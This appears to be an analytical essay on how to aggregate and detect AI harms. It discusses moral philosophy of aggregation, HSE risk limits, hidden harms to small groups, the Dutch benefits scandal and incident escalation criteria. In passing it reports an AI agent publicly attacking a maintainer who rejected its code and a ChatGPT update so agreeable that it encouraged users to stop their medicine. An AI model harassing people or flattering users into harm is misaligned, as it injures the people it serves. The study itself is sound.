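Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) asks whether a principle could be justified to each person it affects. In its simplest form, this means comparing individual claims in pairs. One evicted parent in Case A has a much stronger complaint than one shopper in Case B. Adding shoppers doesn't change this, because no single shopper's complaint gets stronger. Unlike a coin toss, this method can let numbers decide when the claims are equal, so 60,000 evictions would come before 60.

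Counting only the strongest individual claim becomes a problem when harms are serious but unequal, because one death then outweighs any number of people left paralysed. Nearly a third of the people in the survey accepted that conclusion, but Scanlon does not. In a passage that Tomlin quotes, Scanlon allows numbers to count when the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. Otherwise, the greater harm always comes first.

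That matches most people's answers in the survey, but it fits poorly with the idea behind it. No one facing paralysis has a stronger complaint than the person facing death, so a theory that considers each person's complaint separately has trouble explaining why a thousand people facing paralysis should take priority. Tomlin notes this challenge for Scanlon's theory but doesn't pursue it.

### Adding only the claims that are relevant

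In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) turned this idea into a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim, which is stronger the more they would gain from help and the worse off they would be without it. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The decision-maker adds up the relevant claims for each option, giving stronger ones more weight, and chooses the option with the largest total.

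To decide what is "strong enough", Voorhoeve asks how far people may favour themselves. Suppose someone can either prevent their own paraplegia or save a stranger's life. Saving the stranger would be admirable, but morality doesn't demand it. An onlooker can therefore sympathise with the person's wish to put their own claim first, which makes paraplegia relevant to death. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches are not relevant to death, however many there are.

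Applied to Cases A and B, the test works like this:

1. The strongest claims belong to the people who would lose their homes.
2. A shopper who kept $5 when it could have saved a stranger's home would be acting badly, so the shoppers' claims drop out.
3. Only the families' claims remain, and Case A comes first whether there are 2 million shoppers or 2 billion.

If each shopper had lost $3,000, the second step would probably give the opposite result, because many people think they may keep that much even if giving it up would save a stranger's home. All 2 million claims would then count, and Case B would almost certainly come first. The line falls somewhere between $5 and $3,000, and two reasonable assessors could place it differently. Even supporters of the general approach disagree about where it falls. Voorhoeve notes that Frances Kamm thinks paraplegia is not relevant to death in every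 context.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that real health systems spend money on minor ailments while people die of serious ones, and that few people complain. Voorhoeve has two replies. Taxpayers may be willing to pay more for a system that also treats common ailments, in which case treating them takes no money from the dying. And minor ailments sometimes turn into grave ones, as when a cold becomes a dangerous lung infection. The second reply could also support the shoppers' claims. If losing $5 made one shopper in 100,000 miss a payment and lose a home, Case B would include 20 evictions, and those 20 claims would be relevant.

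### Is the relevance view consistent?

Most criticism of this middle position is about its logic. In an example adapted from one that Voorhoeve discusses, a lost finger is relevant to paraplegia but not to death. A decision-maker who can save either a thousand people from paraplegia or a billion people from losing a finger should save the fingers. If saving one person from death becomes a third option, the fingers no longer count. The decision-maker should then prevent the paraplegias, so the new option reverses the choice between the other two even though nobody takes it.

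Voorhoeve replies that ordinary promises work the same way. The owner of a spare room may keep it empty instead of housing an asylum seeker. If an old friend then asks for a stay the owner promised years ago, leaving the room empty becomes wrong, though giving it to the asylum seeker is still permissible. The friend's request changes what the owner may do even if the friend never gets the room.

That reply is reasonable for three separate groups. Tomlin shows that it doesn't work for mixed groups, in which some people face worse harms than others. His examples assume that ten severe impairments outweigh one death and ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment, but that mild impairments are too minor to weigh against a death. The principle is ambiguous for mixed groups because an assessor could compare each claim with the strongest claim anywhere in the case, or only with the strongest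 claim on the opposing side.

If a harm counts only when it is serious enough compared with the strongest claim anywhere, learning that one more person in a group needs help can make the group less worth saving. Suppose a lifeboat crew is on its way to save 100 people from mild impairment, because together they outweigh ten people elsewhere who face severe impairment. The crew then learns that the larger group also includes someone who is dying. The mild impairments no longer count, and the ten severe impairments outweigh the single death, so the crew has to turn the boat around.

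Comparing each claim only with those on the opposing side leads to a different oddity. Suppose ten people facing severe impairment narrowly outweigh one dying person. Now one person with a mild impairment joins the dying person, and a billion people with mild impairments join the ten. The one newcomer counts because the strongest opposing claim is a severe impairment, but the billion don't because they are opposed by a death. The newcomer can therefore change the decision in favour of the dying person, even though a billion people with the same claim joined the other side.

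This criticism matters for AI because most incidents cause harms of differing severity. A faulty medical model might kill one patient, disable several and inconvenience thousands. A framework with a strict cut-off for relevance could wrongly lower an incident's priority when a new report adds a death.

In *Always Aggregate*, Joe Horton extends the criticism to any view on which claims sometimes add up and sometimes don't. He argues that every such view has one of two bad results. Either a losing group can start winning after it gains fewer and weaker claims than the winning group gains, or combining two losing groups, and combining the two groups that beat them, can reverse which side wins. Hart (2025), in *Limited aggregation's non-fatal non-dilemma*, agrees that the first result would be devastating but argues that a careful version of the view can avoid it. The second is unavoidable, but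 Hart considers it tolerable. Mann, in *The relevance view*, also defends the approach against Tomlin.

*Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (Horton, 2020) extends the question to risks of harm. Suppose a regulator has to choose between sparing one person a migraine and sparing another a one-in-a-million chance of death, and chooses to prevent the migraine. If the regulator makes the same choice a million times, with different people each time, there will be a million fewer migraines and, on average, one more death. Someone who thinks that no number of migraines outweighs a death has to reject that combined outcome, even though each decision looked right.

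Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that risk isn't essential to the problem. The philosophical view conflicts with certain principles about how a series of choices should fit together, and Wu argues that those principles already clash with other common intuitions. This may be enough to defend the view, but it helps a framework less, because a framework has to handle thousands of decisions in a row.

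Full aggregation avoids these reversals, which is a serious advantage for a written procedure, but it lets enough $5 losses outrank any number of evictions. I have found no version of either view that avoids both problems, and regulators of physical hazards have acted without one.

### Two limits instead of one total

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) combines totals with limits. Its guide, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, describes a "utility-based" criterion, which compares the benefits of a safety measure with its cost, and an "equity-based" one, which starts from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. HSE finds fault with both. The first sets no upper limit on the risk to any one person, and the second can lead to decisions based on unrealistic worst cases. (A third criterion, which requires the best available technology,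 often ignores cost.)

HSE therefore sorts risks into three regions. At the top, equity dominates, and a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. In the middle, people may tolerate a risk if those responsible keep it as low as is reasonably practicable, and costs and benefits matter more. At the bottom, the risk is broadly acceptable. For deaths, HSE suggests these boundaries:

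| Boundary | Level |
|---|---|
| Individual risk, broadly acceptable | Up to 1 in 1 million a year |
| Individual risk, upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Individual risk, upper limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Societal risk, upper limit for an accident that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year |

To see what the two kinds of limit add, suppose an automated chemical depot exposes each of 200 neighbours to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death per year. The expected number of deaths per year is 200 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2. An automated train-control system exposes each of 10 million passengers to a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million, so the expected number is 1. Judged by expected deaths alone, the train system is five times as bad.

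Under the individual limit, the neighbours take priority instead, because each neighbour's risk is ten times the limit for the public, while each passenger's is a tenth of the level that HSE considers broadly acceptable. But the expected deaths and each passenger's average risk would be the same if the trains had a 1 in 100 chance each year of a collision that kills 100 people. That collision would be 50 times as likely as the societal limit allows.

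| | Depot, separate accidents | Trains, separate accidents | Trains, one large collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 200 | 10 million | 10 million |
| Expected deaths a year | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Individual limit | Exceeded 10 times over | Met | Met |
| Societal limit | Not triggered | Not triggered | Exceeded 50 times over |

Burnup and Smith say that industry uses these boundaries widely, but HSE calls them only guidelines. It says the individual limits rarely constrain British industries, because most keep risks well below them. HSE derived the figure for 50 deaths from the risk around industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers had judged just tolerable. It warns that the figure may not suit very different hazards, such as burst dams or crowd crushes. Applying it to AI would therefore need a separate justification.

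An individual limit also protects a small group only if the assessor measures that group's own risk. In the late 1990s, the average risk of death from gas in Great Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, which looks negligible. If all the deaths had fallen on 1% of the population, that group's risk would have been about 1 in 15,000. Tenants whose landlords skipped safety checks faced a higher risk than average, and HSE took enforcement action despite the low average.

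Limits like these also have a moral drawback. If one person is certain to die and five million people each face a one-in-a-million risk, the individual limit flags only the first case, though the second will kill five people on average. Norcross would protect the five million. Michael Otsuka, in an argument that Tomlin reports, would not add up many people's small risks of death against one person's certainty of serious harm. Critics can fairly object that each of the five people who die will lose as much as the person saved would have lost. HSE partly avoids the dilemma by continuing to weigh costs and benefits below the limit, so a small risk to millions still justifies affordable precautions.

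In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating observes that US health and safety rules often demand more precaution than economic efficiency would justify, and that critics call them irrational for it. Keating defends the rules, arguing that serious physical harm takes away people's ability to run their own lives, so avoiding it should come before providing benefits.

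### Equal risks and large disasters

It would be convenient if fairness to individuals and fear of disasters always pointed the same way. In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved that they can conflict. Two people are enough to show it:

| | No deaths | One death | Two deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each has an independent ½ chance of dying | 25% | 50% | 25% | 1 |
| One is certain to die and the other is safe | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 |

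Someone who wants people to share risk equally prefers the first option, while someone who fears disasters prefers the second because it rules out two deaths.

No single scale of badness based on the number of deaths can satisfy both preferences. Let D(1) be how bad one death is and D(2) how bad two deaths are, with no deaths counting as zero. The first option has an expected badness of ½ × D(1) + ¼ × D(2), and the second has a badness of D(1). The first is therefore better only if two deaths are less than twice as bad as one, but aversion to catastrophe means they are more than twice as bad.

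There are two ways to avoid this problem. One is to link the risks. If a single coin toss decides which of the two people dies, each has a ½ chance of dying and exactly one dies, but real hazards seldom allow this. The other is to stop judging options by the death toll alone and treat an unfair distribution of risk as a separate concern. Separate limits on individual and societal risk do roughly this, because a hazard has to meet both and assessors don't have to convert one into the other.

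Piloting an unproven AI system in one district limits the number of people a fault could hurt, but it puts the whole risk on that district. A national launch would spread the risk evenly, but a single fault could reach everyone. An assessor who looks only at the largest number of people who could be harmed will always favour the pilot, and may never ask why companies or agencies keep choosing the same district.

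### Which combining rule fits which view?

| Position | Combining rule it supports | Case A against Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation (Norcross) | Multiplication, or the equivalent sum of logarithms | A first only if the harm to each person is more than 8,333 times as bad |
| Equity weighting | Multiplication, with extra weight for people who are badly off | A first more easily, but enough shoppers reverse it |
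| Numbers don't count (Taurek) | An unmerged profile that ignores the headcount | No fixed ranking |
| Strongest individual claim | Severity first, with numbers only as a tie-breaker | A first |
| Relevant claims (Scanlon, Voorhoeve) | A severity filter, then multiplication for the claims that remain | A first, however many shoppers |
| Two limits (HSE) | A cap on each person's risk and another on large accidents, then totals | No verdict, because the limits cover only deaths |

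A floor rule fits the relevance view only if the floor is higher than any rating a trivial harm can reach. None of these positions supports rating a harm by its worst dimension when headcount is one of the dimensions. Even Norcross, who thinks enough headaches could outweigh a death, would count the severity of each headache.

The Turing Institute's weighted sum comes close to the relevance view, perhaps unintentionally. For equally likely harms, affecting more people can make up for a difference of one gravity level but not two, so in effect a harm is relevant to another one level above it and irrelevant to anything higher. The formula also avoids the lifeboat problem, because it scores each harm separately and never discards a claim, so adding a death to an incident can't lower the incident's highest score.

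## Why do severe harms to small groups go unseen?

No combining rule can rank a harm that nobody has recorded. The most common measure of an AI system's performance is its average error rate, which barely changes when the system fails a small group.

Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of the cases a system handles, and the system gets 40% of the group's cases wrong and 5% of everyone else's. Its overall error rate is 0.001 × 40% + 0.999 × 5% = 5.035%. A test on 50,000 random cases has a margin of error of about 0.19 percentage points, so it can't distinguish 5.035% from 5%.

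About 50 of those 50,000 cases come from the group. A tester who looked at them separately would find about 20 errors and would almost certainly notice the problem. When the failure rate is that high, the harm goes unseen only because nobody separates the group's results from the rest.

Rare but grave failures are harder to find, even when a tester examines the small group's results separately. If the tester finds no failures in 50 cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper confidence limit at roughly 3 ÷ n after n cases without a failure. If a welfare model would wrongly evict 2% of the group, there is a 36% chance (0.98^50) that 50 test cases include none of these evictions.

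| Cases from the group, none of them failures | Random test needed to include that many | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,000 | 45% |
| 50 | 50,000 | 6% |
| 300 | 300,000 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 3 million | 0.1% |

A tester can avoid the huge random tests by deliberately collecting extra cases from the group, but only after deciding which group to check.

That choice gets harder when the people at risk have several characteristics in common. Suppose one claimant in ten speaks a minority language, one in ten is disabled and one in ten lives in a remote area. If these characteristics are independent, 0.1% of claimants have all three, which is 50 people in a test of 50,000. Adding a fourth independent characteristic that one in ten claimants has leaves five people. If the test finds no failures among those five, the failure rate for the group could still be 45%.

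The number of groups to check also multiplies when characteristics are combined. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) searched US mortgage data for groups that lenders turned down unfairly. Three categories for sex, six for race and six for age give 108 combinations of all three, plus broader groups defined by one or two. They dropped every group with less than 0.1% of applicants, which left 115. The same cutoff would exclude a language minority of 240 people among 300,000 welfare claimants, or 0.08%.

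### A formula that delayed kidney transplants

A faulty formula delayed kidney transplants for Black patients in the US for more than two decades, even though they make up about 30% of the waiting list and would not be a small group in a test set.

Doctors usually estimate kidney function with an equation based on the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) explains that researchers modified the equation in 1999 to adjust Black patients' results, relying on a false theory about creatinine and studies with few Black participants. The adjustment raised a Black patient's reported kidney function by 21.2% in one common equation and 15.9% in another, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*.

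The adjustment mattered because US adults accumulate waiting time for a transplant only once they begin dialysis or their kidney function falls to 20 millilitres a minute. With the larger adjustment, a Black patient's unadjusted result of 20 was reported as 24.2, so the unadjusted result had to fall to 16.5 before waiting time could start.

Hospitals have since restored waiting time to 21,119 candidates, with a median of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years, according to a study that ran to June 2025 (HealthDay, 2026). Howell's (2023) *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* shows that in the first six months of the correction, a quarter of the corrected registrations gained at least 2.8 years and one gained 16.4 years.

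The true number of victims is probably higher, since only people on the waiting list could get time back, which leaves out anyone who died before the correction or whose doctor never referred them. Fewer than a third of Black candidates got time back, and the study's lead researcher suspects that some hospitals lacked the resources to search old records. In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, only 109 of the 274 eligible patients at one hospital got time back; 104 had no suitable laboratory records and nine had died.

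The adjustment for race was an explicit part of the equation, so nobody had to uncover it. Clinicians and communities campaigned against it, as *Promoting Anti-Racism in Clinical Practice* describes, and in 2019 several US organisations began to reconsider it. Two national kidney organisations then set up a task force, which compared 26 ways of estimating kidney function and heard testimony from patients, according to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*. The national transplant network banned race-based calculations from July 2022. Its policy of restoring lost waiting time, set out in OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, took effect in January 2023.

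Auditors would have struggled to find this harm in hospital records, because the faulty formula was also the standard measure of kidney function. It made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier than they were, so their later placement on the transplant list looked correct. Comparing results by group reveals an error only if the tester has a reliable measure of the right answer.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

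A discriminatory algorithm contributed to the Dutch tax authority's wrongful fraud accusations against families. The accusations pushed families into debt, and the authorities took many of their children into foster care. The scandal eventually brought down the government.

About 69,500 parents applied for compensation before the deadline at the end of 2023, according to a progress report in the Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications. In answers published by the Dutch senate in March (Eerste Kamer, 2026), the government put the average payment to a recognised victim at about €40,400 and the total at over €1.7 billion. Those figures imply that roughly 42,000 parents, or about six applicants in ten, were recognised as victims.

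Some recognised victims suffered more than others. According to a letter published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, the government's standard scheme for additional damages does not presume further harm from the affair if a parent repaid less than €2,000 a year for only one or two years. A single severity level for all 42,000 would therefore be too high for some families and far too low for others.

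The scandal is usually dated from 2005 to 2019, but it is less clear when the algorithm played a part. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues use it in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* as an example of an incident without a definite start or end. Nobody knows precisely when the faulty components entered the process, and the harm to a child in foster care does not stop when the parents get their money back.

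Outsiders exposed the scandal. A lawyer for some of the parents fought their cases for years, and in 2017 the national ombudsman published an investigation into the harsh treatment of 232 families. Members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and *RTL Nieuws* kept pressing for answers until parliament held an inquiry. Those 232 families were fewer than 1% of the parents the government later recognised as victims, so anyone who had dismissed the problem as small and local would have badly underestimated its scale.

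This kind of harm is especially hard to see in fraud detection. An agency that judges a model by how many frauds it finds will count each wrongful accusation as a success until somebody overturns it. Each accused family knows only about its own case and may assume it was a one-off mistake.

### Harms spread thinly and harms concentrated on a few

Two very different harms can change an average by the same amount. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a year and an update causes 400 extra errors. The update might have raised everyone's risk of an error by 0.04 percentage points, or raised it by 40 points for one group of 1,000 people and left everyone else's unchanged.

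If the risk rose for one group, as with Case A's concentrated evictions, an assessor needs the results broken down by group. If it rose for everybody, as with Case B's thinly spread $5 losses, every group looks about the same, so an assessor needs a very large count to compare with the count from before the update.

Some harms are spread so thinly that they can't be seen in any single case. Paeth and colleagues cite YouTube's recommendations, which allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any one viewer was harmed, though the effect on public debate could be serious.

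A harm can affect a tiny percentage of users and still reach a very large number of people. According to OpenAI figures that Gomez and colleagues cite, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of a mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. That share is smaller than the 0.1% group in the test set, but it comes to around 500,000 people. They are spread thinly across the user base, and a few of them suffer grave harm.

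### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues tested whether a written procedure would notice harms like these. They designed eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, drawing on rules from public health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety:

| Criterion | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Was AI a cause, and how confident is the assessor? |
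| 2. Scope | Does a legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control? No confirmed harm is necessary. |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, assess them together. |
| 5. Harm | Is it a recognised type of harm, and does it reach severity level 4 or 5? |
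| 6. Spread | Does containing it require several countries to cooperate? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided harm reveal a fault that could affect other systems or countries? |

An incident has three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate, and it normally requires either criterion 3 or a severity of at least 4 with cross-border spread. "Alert" means that countries should share information or offer support. "Discard" means that no international response is necessary.

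The researchers then walked ten incidents through the criteria and varied the facts to see when the result would change:

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used an AI coding tool for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised deepfakes of people without consent | Escalate |
| A platform for AI agents left its database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
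| An AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| An alleged plot to use ricin, with no confirmed role for AI | Discard |
| An army used AI to select targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded a series of AI-assisted influence campaigns | Escalate |
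| A network of websites fed disinformation into AI training data | Escalate |

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause, such as the espionage campaign. The discarded incidents include some of the most serious harms on the list. The procedure excludes the military case, whatever the death toll, because of existing legal exemptions. It excludes the school shooting because the AI system might have detected the danger but did not cause it.

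Of the ten incidents, the deepfakes and the psychological harm are the most relevant to hidden harms. Gomez and colleagues say that both escalated once criterion 4 allowed an assessor to rate the individual cases together. But escalation under criterion 4 requires level 4, and neither incident rated above 3 in any category on the numerical anchors. The result therefore seems to depend on a judgment that the combined harm was severe, which the anchors did not support. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged it differently. Ten incidents are also too few to represent every type of AI risk.

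Even so, the exercise shows that assessors can miss severe harms when they consider incidents one at a time. A single upsetting conversation with a chatbot looks minor, and nobody can prove that the person would have been well without it. A pattern may be obvious across many thousands of users, but neither California's SB 53, with its single-incident requirement, nor the EU's AI Act explains how to detect one.

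### Grouping incidents by shared cause

Under criterion 4, an assessor groups incidents that have the same technical, capability-related or contextual root cause, with a different time window for each type of cause. Even if the assessor grouped the 60 files in Case A, the procedure would still discard the combined incident because it rates only 2 or 3 for severity and does not cross a border. That is reasonable for a procedure about international cooperation, but a national regulator that copied it would need a lower threshold.

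Incidents can be grouped only if somebody has reported them in enough detail. The AI Incident Database relies mainly on public information such as news stories and legal claims. Paeth and colleagues found that reports of crashes involving self-driving cars often lack the technical details needed to tell one crash from another, let alone establish a common cause. They also describe a tension in the Dutch case, which an editor can record as one national scandal or as a separate incident for each family. A single entry shows the pattern but hides how much the families' losses differed.

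Time windows can exclude slow harms. The kidney formula caused delays for 23 years, and a window of a year or two would have split those delays into many small clusters.

Gomez and colleagues say most of these failures happen because one of three requirements isn't met: somebody must hold data on the harm, a definition must cover it, and a trigger must require action. If a welfare agency doesn't record which language its claimants speak, even a well-designed trigger for discrimination against language groups will never activate. Developers often have the best data on how their models behave but the least reason to report a problem, while the people who could judge the damage can't see what caused it. The researchers see this as a reason for mandatory reporting.

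### Monitoring a harm against a tolerance

Some harms never produce an incident because they are continuous, with no distinct start or end. Gomez and colleagues call these "standing conditions". If a regulator treated the psychological harm from chatbots as an international incident, it would be on permanent alert, but if it waited for a distinct event, it might never issue an alert at all.

Their solution comes from finance, where banks track losses from fraud against a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, they propose three steps:

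1. Agree on categories of harm. OpenAI measures signs of mental health crises, while Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential", so nobody can compare or add their figures.
2. Measure each category continuously. Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than 1 in 1,000, with the rate rising between late 2024 and late 2025, but a one-off study can't show what happened next.
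3. Set a tolerance, and report any sudden spike, sustained increase or crossing of a fixed threshold.

Tolerating a set error rate suits thinly spread harms, but it works for a small group only if the tolerance applies to that group. Suppose a welfare model normally cuts off 1% of 300,000 claimants by mistake, or 3,000 people, and the agency tolerates up to 1.2%. The 240 people wrongly cut off in Case A raise the rate to 1.08%, which is still within the tolerance, so the agency does not act. If 2,000 of the claimants speak the minority language, mistakes among them rise from the usual 20 to 260, or from 1% to 13%.

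A baseline can also make an old harm look normal. The kidney formula produced no spike after its introduction, so a monitoring system that began in 2010 would have recorded the longer delays for Black patients as normal. Only a fixed threshold or a comparison between groups could have triggered an alarm. Baselines also need more data than AI incident databases yet have. If developers set their own baselines, they also decide how much harm is normal.

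### Asking the people affected

The victims of a hidden harm often know something went wrong long before an assessor does. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose letting anyone affected by an AI system report a bad experience and having an organisation look for patterns across the reports. In the paper's June 2026 version, they write that they know of no such public scheme in mainstream use for AI.

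Complaints on social media sometimes expose a fault in an AI system. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT so agreeable that it encouraged some users to stop taking their medicine. Users complained online, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. But that fault affected nearly everyone and produced funny screenshots. A fault that affects only a small group of users may never attract enough attention to be fixed.

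Collecting complaints is also not enough. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that came from analysing those complaints together. By contrast, officials search the US database of vaccine side effects for patterns.

In the earlier paper on mortgages, Dai and colleagues supply the statistics for such a search. They compare a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who uses the system. If a group makes up 2% of users but 6% of the reports, it is overrepresented by a factor of 3. That factor has two parts:

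overrepresentation = (group's risk of harm ÷ average risk) × (group's reports per harm ÷ average reports per harm)

An assessor sees only the product of a group's risk and its reporting rate, each relative to the average, and so must make an assumption about reporting to estimate the risk. Suppose the test shows that a group is overrepresented in harm reports by a factor of at least 1.75, and the assessor is confident that no group reports its harms more than 1.25 times as readily as average. The group's risk must then be at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

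The researchers ran three tests on historical reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They used 29 groups defined by age and sex, and set the alarm at twofold overrepresentation. The tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports. The alarm would have come between 22 February and 28 March 2021, before the published studies that confirmed the pattern. However, the tests had an advantage because the researchers already knew which side effect to look for.

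The mortgage experiment was harder. No reports existed, so the researchers simulated them under different assumptions about who would complain. The most balanced of their tests needed between about 400 and 16,000 reports to flag a group, depending on the settings. The groups it flagged first were worse off. On average, lenders rejected their financially healthy applicants at 1.65 to 1.98 times the average rate.

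### Who doesn't report?

The method can miss the people in Case A. Suppose the language minority is three times as likely as other claimants to lose benefits wrongly, but only a third as likely to report a wrongful decision, because the form is in another language or the families fear the agency. The two factors cancel out, so the group's share of the reports matches its share of claimants and the test shows nothing unusual.

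Small groups also take longer to find, even when everyone reports at the same rate. For the simpler type of test, the guaranteed limit on the number of reports needed to trigger an alarm depends on how far the group's share of reports exceeds the alarm level. If that gap halves, the limit becomes about four times as high. For example, suppose two groups are both overrepresented by a factor of 3, and the alarm is set at 2. A group with 10% of users supplies 30% of the reports, 10 points above its alarm level of 20%. A group with 0.1% of users supplies 0.3%, only 0.1 points above its alarm level. The second gap is 100 times smaller, so the limit is about 10,000 times higher. Dai and colleagues confirm that when two groups suffer equally, their tests find the larger one first.

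An organisation can reduce these problems by publicising the scheme in minority languages, accepting reports from relatives or advocates, and checking a random sample of people who did not report. The random check is the most useful because it measures under-reporting directly, but it costs more and, for a very small group, again runs into the problem of having only 50 cases.

### False alarms, privacy and duplicate victims

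Searching many groups for discrimination produces false alarms. Suppose a system is wrong 5% of the time for every group, and a tester examines 100 groups with 50 cases each. If the tester flags any group with six or more errors, each group has a 3.8% chance of a false alarm, so about four groups will seem to face discrimination purely by chance.

The usual correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of groups. In this example, the tester would then need ten errors instead of six to raise an alarm. A group whose true error rate is 15%, three times the average, would trigger an alarm 78% of the time under the six-error rule but only 21% of the time under the ten-error rule. A group with a 40% error rate would trigger both almost always. The six-error rule is better if an alarm only leads someone to read 50 files, and the ten-error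 rule is better if it leads to a public accusation. Dai and colleagues found that the correction delayed their own alarms only slightly, so it may weaken detection less when reports keep arriving.

Correcting for the number of groups does not solve the separate problem of false reports. In one mortgage simulation, the applicants in the worst financial position complained most, and one group's reports per genuine harm reached 2.7 times the average. Such a group could be overrepresented in the reports by a factor of 1.8 while its true risk was only two-thirds of the average. The problem also occurs in practice. About four in ten of the Dutch applications did not lead to recognition as a victim, though many of those parents may have applied in good faith. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate whether harm occurred, not proof that it did.

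Publishing small numbers can also compromise privacy. If an agency reports that all six disabled speakers of a rare language in one town lost their benefits, their neighbours learn something private about each of them. Withholding the number protects the six people but hides the harm. One compromise is to give exact figures to a regulator under a duty of confidentiality and publish only a range.

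The agency also has to record people's language and disabilities before it can count harms to these groups, and it could then use the same data against them, as the Dutch tax authority did with data on second nationalities. But leaving such data out can hide harms. The US vaccine database, for example, does not record race, so Dai and colleagues could not check whether side effects differed by race.

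Finally, an assessor who groups incidents can count the same victim twice. Gomez and colleagues used ten test cases, and two of them, the Russian influence campaigns and the disinformation in training data, share an entry in the AI Incident Database. This overlap doesn't matter when testing escalation rules, but adding up the victims of both cases would count some people twice. An assessor can avoid this by keeping a list of affected people, with codes in place of names, and counting the people on it instead of the reports.

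The kidney correction is a good model. In its first six months, hospitals completed 6,103 corrections, but 52 registrations received more than one. Howell totaled the time restored to each registration and reported 6,047 registrations. That count may still slightly overstate the number of patients, because one patient can register at several hospitals.

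## Do raters agree on how severe a harm is?

Two people who read the same report of a harm often choose different severity levels for it. A difference of one level can decide whether Case A (60 evicted families) or Case B (2 million shoppers who lost $5 each) ranks higher, because the anchors from the 2026 expert survey put the two cases at most one level apart.

Two assessors who both apply an anchor based on total losses will agree that Case B outranks Case A, but they may both be wrong. When raters disagree widely, however, the ranking depends on who did the rating, and no combining rule can correct for that.

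### Why careful readers disagree

Paeth and colleagues drew on seven years of editing the AI Incident Database, which by then held more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports. They trace much of the uncertainty to missing facts, such as how many people a system harmed. Compulsory reporting would fill only some of the gaps, because a developer may not have kept the relevant logs, and nobody can prove from logs what would have happened without the AI.

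Annotators also disagree with one another. They applied CSET's harm categories to 214 incidents, using definitions, examples and questions that the designers kept revising. The revisions reduced the variation between annotators but didn't remove it, partly because annotators have different cultural backgrounds and personal experiences.

Intangible harms are especially difficult to rate because raters often can't tell whether one definitely occurred or only could have. In Case A, anyone can verify that a family lost its home, but raters have to infer discrimination from the pattern across 60 files. One rater may consider the discrimination certain and another only possible, so they could choose different levels even if they agreed on how bad discrimination is.

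For a second set of categories in the database, which covers the technical causes of failures, annotators mark each entry as "known" or "potential", copy the passage they relied on and give their reasons. Readers can then see whether two annotators disagreed about the facts or about how to interpret them.

*AI Harmonics* cites Paeth and colleagues as evidence that curators often give the same incident different severity ratings. Paeth and colleagues explain why ratings differ but don't measure how often they do.

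### How accurate is the MIT tracker?

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the language model behind its incident tracker agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. A pilot study in MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) measured how well two experts agree. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read the reports on ten incidents. They followed the instructions given to the model, used no outside information, and rated each incident for ten kinds of harm, which gave 100 pairs of ratings. They then discussed their differences and agreed on consensus ratings, and the researchers compared eight models with that consensus.

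The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

This kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two ratings, so a 1 against a 4 counts nine times as much as a 1 against a 2. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. Before their discussion, the two reviewers had a kappa of 0.31 for severity, which by convention is only "fair". They agreed more on the incidents' risk levels under the EU's AI Act, with a kappa of 0.56, but that figure comes from only ten pairs of ratings.

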